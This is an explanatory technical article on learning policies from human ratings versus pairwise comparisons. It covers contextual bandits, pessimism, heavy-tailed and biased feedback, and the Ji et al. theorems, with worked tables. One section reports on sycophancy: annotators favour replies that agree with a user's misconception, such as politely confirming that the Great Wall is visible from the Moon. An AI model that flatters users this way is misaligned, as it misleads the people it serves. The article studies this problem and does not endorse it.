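# How human bias and noise affect guarantees for learning policies from preferences

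## Contextual bandits, ratings and comparisons

A contextual bandit is a single-step decision problem in which a decision-maker sees a context, chooses an action, and receives a reward that depends on both. For example, a doctor picks a drug for each patient, or a chatbot picks a reply to each question. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each context, or the probability of each action. In the offline version, a learner must find a good policy from a fixed set of past records and cannot test actions itself.

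Developers often cannot measure the reward, such as the quality of a reply, so they ask people for either a rating (a number for one action on an absolute scale) or a comparison (a choice of the better of two actions in the same context). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on people's judgements, relies heavily on comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats RLHF as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the reply as the action. The annotators who ranked replies for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, looked only at the current prompt, so a one-step model is enough.

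People's answers vary from day to day and are sometimes biased, and some of that error ends up in the policy. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether ratings or comparisons support a better mathematical guarantee on the learned policy.

Suppose a chatbot receives three questions, equally often, and has two candidate replies to each. Each reply has a true reward, a number representing its actual worth. Theorists judge every policy by these rewards, although nobody observes them.

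| Question | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| You can see the Great Wall from the Moon, right? | 0.8 (corrects the user) | 0.6 (politely agrees) |
| Write me a limerick about rain. | 0.2 | 0.3 |

### What a guarantee promises

The best policy picks A, A and B, for an average reward of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.67 per question. Any other policy's suboptimality is how far its average true reward falls below this. For a learned policy π and the best policy π*, it is the average of r(s, π*(s)) − r(s, π(s)) over contexts s. A policy that errs only on the Great Wall question loses 0.2 a third of the time, so its suboptimality is about 0.067. Erring only on the limerick gives a suboptimality of 0.033, and tossing a coin for every question gives 0.13. The measure is usefully lenient, because confusing the replies that are hardest to tell apart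 adds the least suboptimality.

Guarantees in this field bound the suboptimality in terms of n, the number of records, and the usual bound shrinks like 1/√n. The square root comes from averaging, since the average of m independent ratings of one reply, each with standard deviation σ, typically differs from its expected value by about σ/√m. If no estimate is off by more than b, a policy that takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2b, because the estimate may be b too high for the chosen action and b too low for the best one.

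The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. A bound of 0.2 at 1,000 records falls to 0.1 at 4,000 and to 0.02 at 100,000. The constant in front of 1/√n depends on the number of contexts and actions and on which actions the records include. The guarantee usually holds with high probability, say 95%, because any dataset can be unrepresentative by chance.

The 1/√n rate is common but not universal. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that suboptimality can fall like 1/n when the records come almost entirely from the best policy. The rate also depends on the objective. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies objectives that penalize a policy for deviating from a reference policy. For one standard version of that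 penalty, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε records, compared with 1/ε² under a 1/√n guarantee.

An upper bound limits the loss on every problem that meets the theorem's assumptions, though a method may do far better on a particular one. A lower bound establishes that there is at least one problem on which a given method, or any method, must lose a stated amount. Proving that comparisons beat ratings in the worst case requires an upper bound for comparisons that is below a lower bound for ratings. Both bounds must also apply to people who make the same kinds of mistake.

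### Actions that look best by luck

The argument about 2b holds only if every estimate is accurate, including estimates for actions that hardly appear in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0, so its true average is 1/4. If one of these others appears only once in the data, it has a 1/4 chance of showing a perfect record. With ten such actions, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 94%. A learner that picks the action with the highest observed average will then choose an action with a perfect record instead of the best one.

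Collecting more records does not fix this in general, because there can always be another rarely seen action that scored high by luck. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every sample size of 500 or more, there is a bandit problem where the highest-average rule loses nearly 0.3 on average, even though the best action accounts for more than 90% of the draws.

Pessimism is the standard defence. The learner subtracts a penalty from each action's average reward before comparing them, and the penalty shrinks as the action appears more often. For rewards between 0 and 1, one possible penalty is √(log(2A/δ)/(2m)), where A is the number of actions, m is how often this action appears and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With eleven actions and δ = 0.05, the lucky action, seen once with a score of 1, receives a penalty of about 1.74 and drops to −0.74. If the best action appears 1,000 times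 with an average of 0.5, its penalty is about 0.055 and it drops to about 0.445, so the learner picks it.

The proof assumes that the penalty b(a) for each action a is at least as large as the error in its estimated reward. Every action's penalised score is then no higher than its true reward. The chosen action has the highest penalised score, so its true reward is at least the penalised score of the best action, a*. That score is at most 2b(a*) below the true reward of a*. The bound therefore depends only on how often the data include the best action, even if some bad actions are rarely seen.

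That remaining quantity is called coverage. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it by dividing how often each context arises by how often the records contain that context together with its best action. Their coefficient C* is the largest of these ratios. In the chatbot example, records spread evenly over the six question-reply pairs give C* = (1/3)/(1/6) = 2. If only one record in a hundred contains the reply that corrects the user about the Great Wall, C* rises to about 33. Up to logarithmic factors, their guarantee for contextual bandits is √(S(C* − 1)/n) + S/n, where S is the number of contexts and n is the number of records. The uneven dataset therefore needs about 32 times as many records as the even one to reach the same leading term.

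A penalty cannot make up for missing data on the best action. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) separate two sources of loss: "spurious correlation", where an irrelevant action looks good by chance, and "intrinsic uncertainty", where the data lack information about the best action. They prove that pessimism removes the first and that the second is unavoidable.

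Learning from comparisons has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues construct problems on which a policy that maximizes the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, when the estimate is the maximum-likelihood one (the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable). With a pessimistic version of the estimate, the loss is guaranteed to shrink at a rate of 1/√n if the compared pairs meet a coverage condition. In both settings, the guarantee relies on the penalty exceeding the estimation error, and whether it does depends on how people's answers vary.

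### Noise, and two kinds of bias

Noise is random variation that averages out over many answers. If an annotator tends to rate the egg reply 0.8 in the morning and 1.0 after lunch, the average of many ratings will approach 0.9. Bias is a systematic departure from the true reward that remains however many answers are collected. In 2015, Janowski and Pinson proposed a model for studies of perceived quality in which a rating is the true reward plus a fixed bias for the item plus Gaussian noise. Ji and colleagues object that such a bias can give a worse action a higher expected rating than the best one, in which case no learner can recover the best policy from the ratings.

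They therefore let a rating be any function h(r, ε) of the true reward r and a random disturbance ε, and write h̄(r) for its average over ε. They call this average the biased reward and require it to increase strictly with r. The bias can then stretch or squeeze the scale, but better actions still get higher average ratings. Their example is h̄(r) = r², for annotators with extreme tastes who mark down weak items more than strong ones. In the chatbot table, this bias widens the gap between the egg replies from 0.5 to 0.65 and the Great Wall gap from 0.2 to 0.28, but shrinks the limerick gap from 0.1 to 0.05. With unlimited data the best policy is still A, A, B, but the bias changes how hard each gap is to detect.

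An order-reversing bias ranks a worse action above a better one on average in some contexts. Suppose annotators add 0.3 to any reply that agrees with the user. The polite reply about the Great Wall then averages 0.9 against 0.8 for the correct one. A learner with a million ratings chooses the wrong policy with high confidence, and its suboptimality stays at 0.067 however many more ratings it gets. With a bonus of 0.1, the polite reply would average 0.7 and the correct reply would still rank first. The bias reverses the order when it favors the worse action by more than the true gap between the two.

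There is some evidence for this bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses pairs in which one reply endorses the user's view and the other is true, and suggests that annotators might favour the first because they reward agreement or because they share the user's misconception. It is less clear how common this is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in three preference datasets the preferred replies validated the user only somewhat more on average, with many ties, and that the gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. The Great Wall question is therefore better read as an example of a problem that arises on some prompts than as typical of preference data.

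### From gaps in reward to choices

Comparisons need a model of their own, because a choice between two replies contains no number. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, which goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952. The probability that a person prefers action a to action a′ is

P(a preferred to a′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βg)), where g = r(a) − r(a′).

The logistic curve is the link function that turns the gap g into a choice probability. The factor β sets how sharply people respond to the gap. It is called the rationality parameter or, in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), the inverse temperature. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the better option. The plain BTL model is the case β = 1 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

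Under that setting, people are very indecisive. The largest possible gap on a reward scale from 0 to 1 is between a perfect reply and a worthless one. Even then, a person picks the perfect reply only 73% of the time and the worthless one 27% of the time. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives this range of choice probabilities, 0.27 to 0.73, as a reason to estimate the temperature from data. The table shows direct calculations for the chatbot example. Its last two columns give the number of independent comparisons needed for the majority to be right with 95% probability.

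| Question | Gap | Better reply wins, β = 1 | Better reply wins, β = 5 | Comparisons needed, β = 1 | Comparisons needed, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0.5 | 62% | 92% | about 43 | 3 |
| Great Wall | 0.2 | 55% | 73% | about 270 | 11 |
| Limerick | 0.1 | 52% | 62% | about 1,080 | about 43 |

For a small gap g, the number of comparisons needed is close to 11/(βg)², so m comparisons of one pair can miss a gap of up to about 3.3/(β√m). This limit shrinks at the usual 1/√m rate and is inversely proportional to β.

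Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap between the two replies' rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged, so "β = 1" has no meaning until the scale of the rewards is fixed. Ji and colleagues let true rewards run from 0 to R, so R = 5 with β = 1 is equivalent to β = 5 with rewards from 0 to 1. Adding a constant to the rewards of both replies to a question also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons within a context therefore reveal only differences in reward, which are all that a policy needs.

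No positive β can express order-reversing bias, because under any positive β the better action wins more than half the time. The model can therefore represent careless errors but not a mistake that most people share. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Linda problem of the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If true reward stands for correctness, the right answer wins less than half the time, so no positive β fits.

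### Two versions of one result

Ji and colleagues released their paper in July 2023, when the success of InstructGPT and ChatGPT had made comparisons the favoured form of feedback but little theory explained why. They claimed in their first abstract that their theory "provably shows the benefits of preference-based methods", with lower suboptimality than learning from ratings. However, their theorems assumed that ratings were distorted by h̄ and carried noise of a fairly general form, while comparisons followed the plain BTL model with the undistorted true reward. The proven advantage could therefore come from comparing itself or from the assumption that people who compare are unbiased.

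The abstract of the paper's October 2023 revision is more guarded. It describes a theoretical comparison of the two approaches that shows how bias and uncertainty in the models of feedback affect the guarantees. The revision also considers comparisons with the same bias as ratings, and in that case comparisons lose their advantage. The result therefore depends on whether people are less biased when they compare than when they rate, which a theorem can only assume.

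Part of the problem doesn't involve psychology, and theorists are still working on it. Given ratings of several actions in each context, a learner can fit either the ratings or the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that contain an arbitrary shift for each context. For example, annotators might rate every limerick 0.2 too low. Subtracting one rating from another in the same context cancels the shift exactly. When the learner chooses among finitely many candidate reward functions, this removes an error term from the guarantee. But when the reward is a linear function of known features, Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better, because taking differences can increase the variance of the estimate enough to outweigh the benefit of removing the bias.

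## Noise in ratings: when a penalty for rarely seen actions is too small

When an action has only one rating, its penalty must cover the noise in one person's answer. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on how often people give ratings far from the average.

### The additive model

The usual model of ratings comes from research on video quality. In *Subject Bias*, Janowski and Pinson (2014) described a viewer's score for a clip as the sum of the clip's true quality, the viewer's own bias, and a random error that averages zero. Across nine datasets with five-level scales, a typical viewer's bias lay between −0.6 and 0.6 points, and the standard deviation of a viewer's errors ranged from 0.43 to 1.18. In the one dataset they tested for Gaussian errors, about two-thirds of viewers had errors that looked Gaussian.

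Viewers also disagree with themselves. *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment* (Janowski and Pinson, 2015) found that nobody who scored the same clips several times repeated their scores exactly, and that the random part of a score spans about half the scale. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) lets the size of the random error differ between viewers, so that someone who scores at random gets little weight in the final average.

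In the version that Ji and colleagues criticise, the bias belongs to the item instead of the viewer. A viewer who rates everything half a point too high still ranks the clips correctly on average, but separate biases for each item can reorder them. The objection by Ji and colleagues that the older model can hide the best action therefore applies more to their version than to the original. They also object that simple additive noise is too regular to describe how people rate.

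### What a heavier tail means

Their own rating model is h(r, ε), where r is the true reward and ε is a random Gaussian disturbance. For each r, h is a polynomial of degree q in ε, and they require the noise to be symmetric around its average. Additive Gaussian noise is the case q = 1. Their main example is r² + r²ε|ε|. The term ε|ε| keeps the sign of ε and squares its size, so a disturbance of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25 and a disturbance of 3 grows to 9. Multiplying this term by r² makes ratings of good items vary more than ratings of bad ones.

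The function ε|ε| is not a polynomial, and no polynomial of even degree can meet the symmetry condition, because its most extreme values all have the same sign. Ji and colleagues therefore extend their theory to noise whose tail is no heavier than a polynomial's.

The tail of a distribution describes how fast large deviations become rare. For Gaussian noise, the probability of exceeding t standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). For noise of degree q, the exponent grows only like t^(2/q), so noise distributions with the same variance can give very different probabilities of large deviations. By direct calculation, the chance that one rating lands more than 6.54 standard deviations above its average is about 1 in 33 billion for Gaussian noise, 1 in 2,600 for ε|ε| and 1 in 600 for ε³.

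None of these noise distributions is especially extreme. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses "heavy-tailed" only for noise with a tail heavier than exponential, which sometimes lacks a finite variance. By that definition, ε³ is heavy-tailed and ε|ε| narrowly is not. Both have a finite variance, so the average of m ratings still approaches its expected value at the usual 1/√m rate. The problem arises with actions that have very few ratings.

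### The lower-confidence-bound algorithm

Ji and colleagues analyse the standard pessimistic method, known as the lower-confidence-bound (LCB) algorithm, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces through the same kind of offline bandit. As before, the learner subtracts a penalty from each action's average rating and picks the action with the highest score. For an action with m ratings, the penalty is now

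b = c·√(V² log(SA/δ)/m),

and the learner replaces any negative score with zero. Here c is a constant and V² is an upper bound on the variance of a rating, whatever the true reward. S, A and δ are still the numbers of contexts and actions and the accepted chance of failure. (The published pseudocode divides an action's summed ratings by the total number of records, which must be a slip, since the proofs treat the result as an average.)

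The penalty includes a logarithm because it has to hold for every action at once. With one context and A actions, each action can have a failure probability of δ/A. A Gaussian variable exceeds t standard deviations with probability at most e^(−t²/2), and setting this equal to δ/A gives t = √(2 log(A/δ)). So c = √2 is a sensible choice for Gaussian noise.

The penalty of Rashidinejad and colleagues relied on rewards lying between 0 and 1. Polynomial noise has no such limits, so Ji and colleagues use the variance instead. But the variance only loosely limits how often a rating lands six or seven standard deviations from the mean.

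### One lucky rating among thousands

Their Theorem 1 shows that this gap can make the algorithm fail. If the penalty constant is fixed and the noise has q of at least 2, then for every sufficiently large n there is a problem on which the algorithm loses a constant share of the reward range on average, even though the best action supplies half of the data.

The problem has one context and n² actions. Each rating is for the best action with probability 1/2, and the other n² − 1 actions, all equally poor, share the remaining probability. With n = 10,000, there are 100 million actions, and about 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings are for poor ones, so few if any poor actions are rated more than once. The proof shows that the probability of no poor action being rated twice is at least 1/e, and a direct calculation gives about 88%.

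Each rated poor action's average is now a single rating. The algorithm chooses such an action over the best one if the noise in that rating exceeds the poor action's penalty plus the gap between the two actions' true average ratings, minus the best action's small penalty.

With A = 10⁸, δ = 0.05 and c = √2, the penalty on a single rating is √(2 log(2 × 10⁹)), or about 6.5 standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian, the chance that it exceeds the penalty in at least one of the 5,000 ratings is about 1 in 7 million. If the noise is ε|ε|, it should exceed the penalty in about two of them. The table repeats this calculation for other values of n, ignoring the gap between the good action and the poor ones.

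| Ratings (n) | Actions (n²) | Penalty on one rating, in standard deviations | Ratings expected to exceed it, noise ε\|ε\| | Ratings expected to exceed it, noise ε³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 5.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 6.5 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 7.2 | 10 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 7.8 | 58 | 455 |

A gap between the best action's average rating and the others' reduces this risk only modestly. If the gap is one standard deviation, the expected number at n = 10,000 drops from 1.9 to 0.8, and the chance that some poor action wins is still about 56%. A gap of two standard deviations lowers that chance to about 28%.

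More data makes things worse here because the number of poor actions with a rating grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only like the square root of log n. Under Gaussian noise, the chance that one rating exceeds the penalty falls at least as fast as 1/n², which more than offsets the growth in the number of these actions. For q of 2 or more, the chance falls more slowly than any power of n, too slowly to offset this growth.

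Ji and colleagues subtract 0.17 and 0.63 from 1 to conclude that a poor action wins with probability at least 0.2. The 0.63 should be about 0.637, because they subtract a small term that they should add. The error doesn't invalidate the theorem, since the true probability approaches 1 as n grows.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem uses a different problem for each n, with more actions as n grows, so it does not describe a single problem on which learning fails as data accumulate. If the number of actions stays at 100 million while ratings keep arriving, every action in the data eventually has many ratings, the averages stabilize, the penalties shrink, and the algorithm finds the best action.

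The theorem rules out a guarantee that works for any number of actions, which still matters. For a problem with one context and rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a bound of 2√(C* log(2A/δ)/n), where the number of actions, A, appears only inside the logarithm. With 100 million actions, 10,000 records and C* = 2, the bound limits the loss to about 0.13 with 90% probability.

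Having more actions than ratings is also plausible, since a chatbot could give far more replies than anyone will ever rate. However, a practical learner would use ratings of similar replies to judge a new one, rather than keep a separate average for every reply. The theorem's setting doesn't allow this because it treats actions as unrelated.

The effect the theorem describes can also require more ratings than any dataset will ever contain. V² has to cover the noisiest possible rating, and in the example r² + r²ε|ε| the noise is greatest for the best items. Ji and colleagues apply the theorem to this example with a best reward of 3/4 and poor rewards of 1/2. A poor action's ratings then have only a quarter of the maximum standard deviation, so a penalty of 6.5 times that maximum is 26 times the poor action's own standard deviation. With σ = 1 (the standard deviation of ε) and the same penalty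 constant, the chance that any poor action wins at n = 10,000 is about 3 in 100 million. The theorem is correct for this example, but the expected number of poor actions that win reaches one only at around 10²⁵ ratings.

Real rating scales also have limits. On a five-level scale, no score can be more than 4 points above an item's average, so noise with a standard deviation above 0.61 points can never exceed a penalty of 6.5 standard deviations. Most of the viewers studied by Janowski and Pinson probably vary more than that. Even with a standard deviation of 0.43, their lowest figure, the penalty would cut a single top score of 5 to about 2.2. A learner that knows the limits of the scale can also use a penalty based on its width, which is valid for any shape of noise. Theorem 1 matters most for feedback that has no fixed limits, or whose limits are very far apart compared with the usual spread.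 Ji and colleagues argue that human noise can be complex, but they do not estimate q from any ratings.

In this problem, the learner could ignore the scores and succeed by picking the most-rated action, because the best action has about 5,000 ratings and almost every other has one or none. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this rule does very well when the best action makes up more than half of the data and can fail completely when it makes up less. They point out that the LCB algorithm turns into this rule as its penalty grows, so at any given n, a large enough constant c would solve the problem. The theorem still holds because it fixes c before letting n grow.

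### Does the learner need to know the noise?

Ji and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that "the learner needs to know the shape of the noise distribution". Their Theorem 3 shows that the loss does shrink to zero when the learner knows the noise and uses a larger penalty, with log(SA/δ) raised to the power q. The rate depends on the bias in the ratings.

But Theorem 3 also requires far more data. The number of ratings, n, must exceed 8 log(2SA/δ)/d, where d is the probability of sampling the rarest action that the data can include. In the problem from Theorem 1 with 100 million actions, d is about 1 in 200 million, so n must exceed about 35 billion, whereas the failure occurs with 10,000 ratings. Increasing n doesn't help, because d shrinks like 1/n² and the required number of ratings always exceeds n.

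The two theorems therefore differ in both what the learner knows and how much data it has, and comparing them does not isolate the value of knowing the noise. In fact, for noise like ε|ε|, that knowledge is worth little once the data requirement is met. Ji and colleagues derive a penalty for this case with two terms, where L stands for log(SA/δ):

√(64σ⁴L/m) + 8σ²L/m.

The first term has the same form as the penalty based on variance. The second reflects the heavier tail and matters mainly when m is small. Theorem 3's requirement ensures, with high probability, that every action has at least 4L ratings. The second term is then at most half of the first. A learner that knew only the variance could get the same protection with a constant c of about 7.

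Knowing the noise helps on the problem from Theorem 1. The penalty has to be about 21.5 standard deviations, instead of 6.5, to bring the failure probability for one ε|ε| rating down to δ/A. The 5,000 lone ratings would then almost never cause a mistake. Theorem 3 cannot be used to prove this because its proof needs plenty of data on every action, although the basic argument for pessimism needs it only on the best action.

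### Repairs that need only the variance

A learner can also succeed without knowing the shape of the noise by using the median-of-means estimator, which splits an action's ratings into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. One extreme rating can distort only one block's average. In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) use this estimator and two other robust averages for bandits that choose actions as they learn. They show that finite variance is enough for guarantees of the same order as with Gaussian-like noise.

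A robust average such as median-of-means can't reduce the noise in a single rating, because the median of one number is that number. For 100 million actions and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the median-of-means formula gives about 170 blocks, or roughly 350 ratings if each block has two. A cautious learner can score every action with fewer ratings than this as zero. Zero is the lowest average rating in the model of Ji and colleagues, so this never overestimates an action's average rating.

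On the problem from Theorem 1, this rule gives every poor action a score of zero. The best action, with 5,000 ratings, gets a penalty of about 0.9 standard deviations, and the rule picks it if its average rating is more than twice this penalty. With a million ratings in total, the penalty drops to 0.11 standard deviations. The rule needs a bound on the variance and no other information about the noise. Theorem 1 therefore shows a weakness of using plain averages with a variance-based penalty, not a limit on what a learner can get from ratings.

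The repair has drawbacks. Its constants are large, it needs the bound on the variance as an input, and the learner must choose its confidence level in advance. According to the survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), Catoni's estimator, another robust average, which limits the influence of extreme observations, also needs the confidence level in advance, and its basic form needs the variance as an input.

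### Recent work on heavy-tailed data

Zhu, Wan and colleagues estimate each action's value separately on each block of data and score the action by a low quantile of these estimates instead of the median. This builds in pessimism without a penalty formula, because actions with unstable estimates get low scores. The method also does not require the rewards to have finite variance. In tests on simulated control tasks with artificial heavy-tailed noise, it scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high as the version without this block-based scoring.

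Their theory still requires good coverage. The error bound includes a factor that, for a table of separate actions, is one divided by the smallest sampling probability. In the problem from Theorem 1, that factor is about 200 million.

A different approach estimates the value of a whole policy by reweighting the records. An action's reward counts for more if the policy would choose that action more often than it appears in the data. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average of these weighted rewards z with (1/λ) log(average of e^(λz)), where λ is negative. Very large values of z then contribute almost nothing. In a small test with ten draws from a heavy-tailed distribution whose mean is 1, this cut the mean squared error from 1.54 to 0.13 but introduced a persistent bias of about 0.16.

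Their bound shrinks like 1/√n if the weighted rewards have a bounded second moment. That condition fails on the growing problems of Theorem 1, where a policy that always takes one poor action has a weight of about 2n². Their method also assumes positive rewards, so it guards against scores that are high by chance but not against extreme negative ones.

*Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) removes some of these restrictions by using Catoni's estimator to get bounds that depend on the variance of the rewards and only logarithmically on their range. However, the learner in that paper chooses its own actions, so it can retry one that looks suspiciously good.

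*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses fixed data and does not require the data to cover every action well. It estimates the whole distribution of rewards, and its bounds on that distribution hold even for unbounded rewards. Turning them into a bound on the average reward requires a bounded reward scale, because a tiny probability of an enormous reward can change the average by any amount. On a bounded scale, a penalty based on its width would already have prevented the failure in Theorem 1.

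## Bias in ratings: distorted scales that keep the right order

As an action gets more ratings, their average approaches its biased reward h̄(r) rather than its true reward r. On the squared scale, h̄(r) = r², the average for a reply worth 0.6 approaches 0.36. A learner that doesn't know the scale cannot correct for this. It may not need to, since it only has to find the best action, but the distortion changes how many ratings that takes.

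### Three conditions on the scale

Ji and colleagues place three conditions on their rating model. Condition 1 requires h̄ to start at zero as well as to increase strictly, so an action worth nothing has an average rating of zero. Condition 2 is the symmetry of the noise. Condition 3 limits how unevenly the scale can stretch. There must be constants C₁ and C₂ such that

h̄⁻¹(y₁) − h̄⁻¹(y₂) ≤ C₁ · h̄⁻¹(y₁ − y₂) for all average ratings y₁ ≥ y₂, and

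h̄(r₁) − h̄(r₂) ≤ C₂ · h̄(r₁ − r₂) for all true rewards r₁ ≥ r₂.

The inverse h̄⁻¹ converts an average rating back into the true reward. Both halves of the condition use the bottom of the scale as a benchmark, because h̄(r₁ − r₂) is the average rating of an action worth r₁ − r₂, which is also the gap between that rating and the average rating of an action worth nothing. The first half means the scale is nowhere much flatter than it is near zero, and the second means it is nowhere much steeper.

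### Why the best action stays identifiable

Under Condition 1, better actions receive higher ratings on average, so with enough ratings a learner can identify the best action in every context, even without access to h̄. This requires a policy that can choose its action in each context independently of the others.

The argument also assumes that all annotators use the same scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) drops that assumption. In its basic setting, two reviewers each score one of two papers, and each reviewer may distort the scale arbitrarily. Suppose one reviewer squares the true value and the other takes its square root. A paper worth 0.6 then gets 0.36 from the first reviewer, and a paper worth 0.5 gets 0.71 from the second. The worse paper gets the higher score, even though each reviewer's own scale keeps papers in the right order.

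This problem disappears if every item's raters are drawn at random from the same pool, because the average of increasing scales is also increasing. With equal numbers of the two kinds of reviewer, the papers average about 0.57 and 0.48, which is the right order. Differences between reviewers then act as extra noise. So h̄ can describe a varied group of annotators, but not a dataset in which particular people always rate particular items.

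Chance can also make the argument fail. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study changes to a reward function that, like h̄, keep its order and leave zero at zero. They find that in problems with many decisions in sequence, knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough to find the best policy when those outcomes depend on chance.

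In a one-step example, one action always leads to an outcome worth 0.6, and another leads to an outcome worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its true average is 0.5. If annotators rate the outcomes on a squared scale, the outcomes stay in order, but the first action averages 0.36 and the second still averages 0.5, so the worse action gets the higher average rating. Ji and colleagues avoid this reversal by giving each action one fixed true reward and applying h̄ to that number.

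### From an error in ratings to a loss in reward

The proof of the upper bound, Theorem 3, starts from the usual argument for pessimism, which shows that the chosen action's biased reward is at most 2b below the best action's, where b is the penalty on the best action. Suboptimality is measured in true reward, so the proof then uses the first half of Condition 3 to convert this gap into a bound of C₁ · h̄⁻¹(2b) on the true loss.

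With the penalty for known noise, Theorem 3 bounds the loss by a constant times

h̄⁻¹(√(V² log^q(SA/δ) / (n·d(s, a)))),

averaged over the contexts and actions that the best policy produces. Here V² and q are the variance bound and the degree of the noise, as before, and d(s, a) is the probability that a rating in the data is for action a in context s.

Theorem 2 is the corresponding lower bound. Ji and colleagues state that when the data cover all actions equally, there is a problem on which the algorithm loses at least a constant times h̄⁻¹(V/√n) on average. They say this holds for any penalty, since equal coverage makes pessimism unnecessary. They conclude that bias slows learning even if the learner knows the noise and has plenty of data on every action.

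On an undistorted scale, h̄⁻¹(V/√n) is V/√n, the usual rate. On the squared scale, the inverse is a square root, so the expression becomes √V/n^(1/4). Halving it takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with four times as many on the undistorted scale. Corollaries 2 and 3 apply the two theorems to the example r² + r²ε|ε| and give lower and upper bounds with this n^(−1/4) rate.

The constants in Corollary 3 are large. One example is a single context with two equally covered actions, rewards from 0 to 1, σ = 1 (the standard deviation of ε) and δ = 0.05. With 10,000 ratings, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. Its main term falls to 0.1 only with about 300 million ratings.

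### A case where the slow rate is real

A flat scale can slow learning. Suppose two actions have true rewards 0 and x, and the noise in every rating has a standard deviation of 0.25. With 5,000 ratings of each action, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.25·√(2/5,000), or 0.005.

If the ratings are undistorted, a true gap of 0.005 equals one standard deviation of this noise. On the squared scale, a true gap of x becomes a rated gap of x², so x must be √0.005, or about 0.07, for the rated gap to equal one standard deviation. In both cases the learner picks the worse action about 16% of the time, but the loss from that mistake is 14 times as large on the squared scale. The table lists the true gap needed to match one standard deviation of noise for different amounts of data.

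| Total ratings | Undistorted scale | Squared scale, worse action worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.022 |

A hundred times as much data shrinks the gap tenfold on the undistorted scale but only about threefold on the squared one.

*The Root Finding Problem Revisited* (Yu, Banerjee and Ritov, 2025) derives the same rate for a related problem, finding where a curve crosses zero from noisy measurements of its height. If the height near the crossing grows like the distance from it raised to a power γ, the method's error shrinks like n^(−1/(2γ)), up to logarithmic factors. This rate is n^(−1/2) for an ordinary sloping curve (γ = 1) and n^(−1/4) for one that flattens quadratically (γ = 2).

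Yu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a better power of n when the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere. This holds even if the curve is strictly increasing and the method can choose where to measure. Their task is to locate a point rather than choose between actions, but both tasks are hard where the curve is nearly flat, because a small error in height there corresponds to a large error in position.

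### Where the distortion helps

The squared scale is flat only near zero. Its slope at reward r is 2r, so it is flatter than the true scale below 0.5 and steeper above. With the same noise and 10,000 ratings, the gap that equals one standard deviation is 0.07 when the worse action is worth 0, about 0.022 when it is worth 0.1, and 0.005 when it is worth 0.5, the same as without distortion. When the worse action is worth 0.9, the gap is about 0.0028, so the biased ratings separate two good actions better than unbiased ones would.

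The chatbot example contains both effects. The next table shows how many ratings each reply needs for the better one to have the higher average with 95% probability, assuming Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Question | True gap | Gap on the squared scale | Ratings per reply, undistorted | Ratings per reply, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0.5 | 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| Great Wall | 0.2 | 0.28 | 9 | 5 |
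| Limerick | 0.1 | 0.05 | 34 | 136 |

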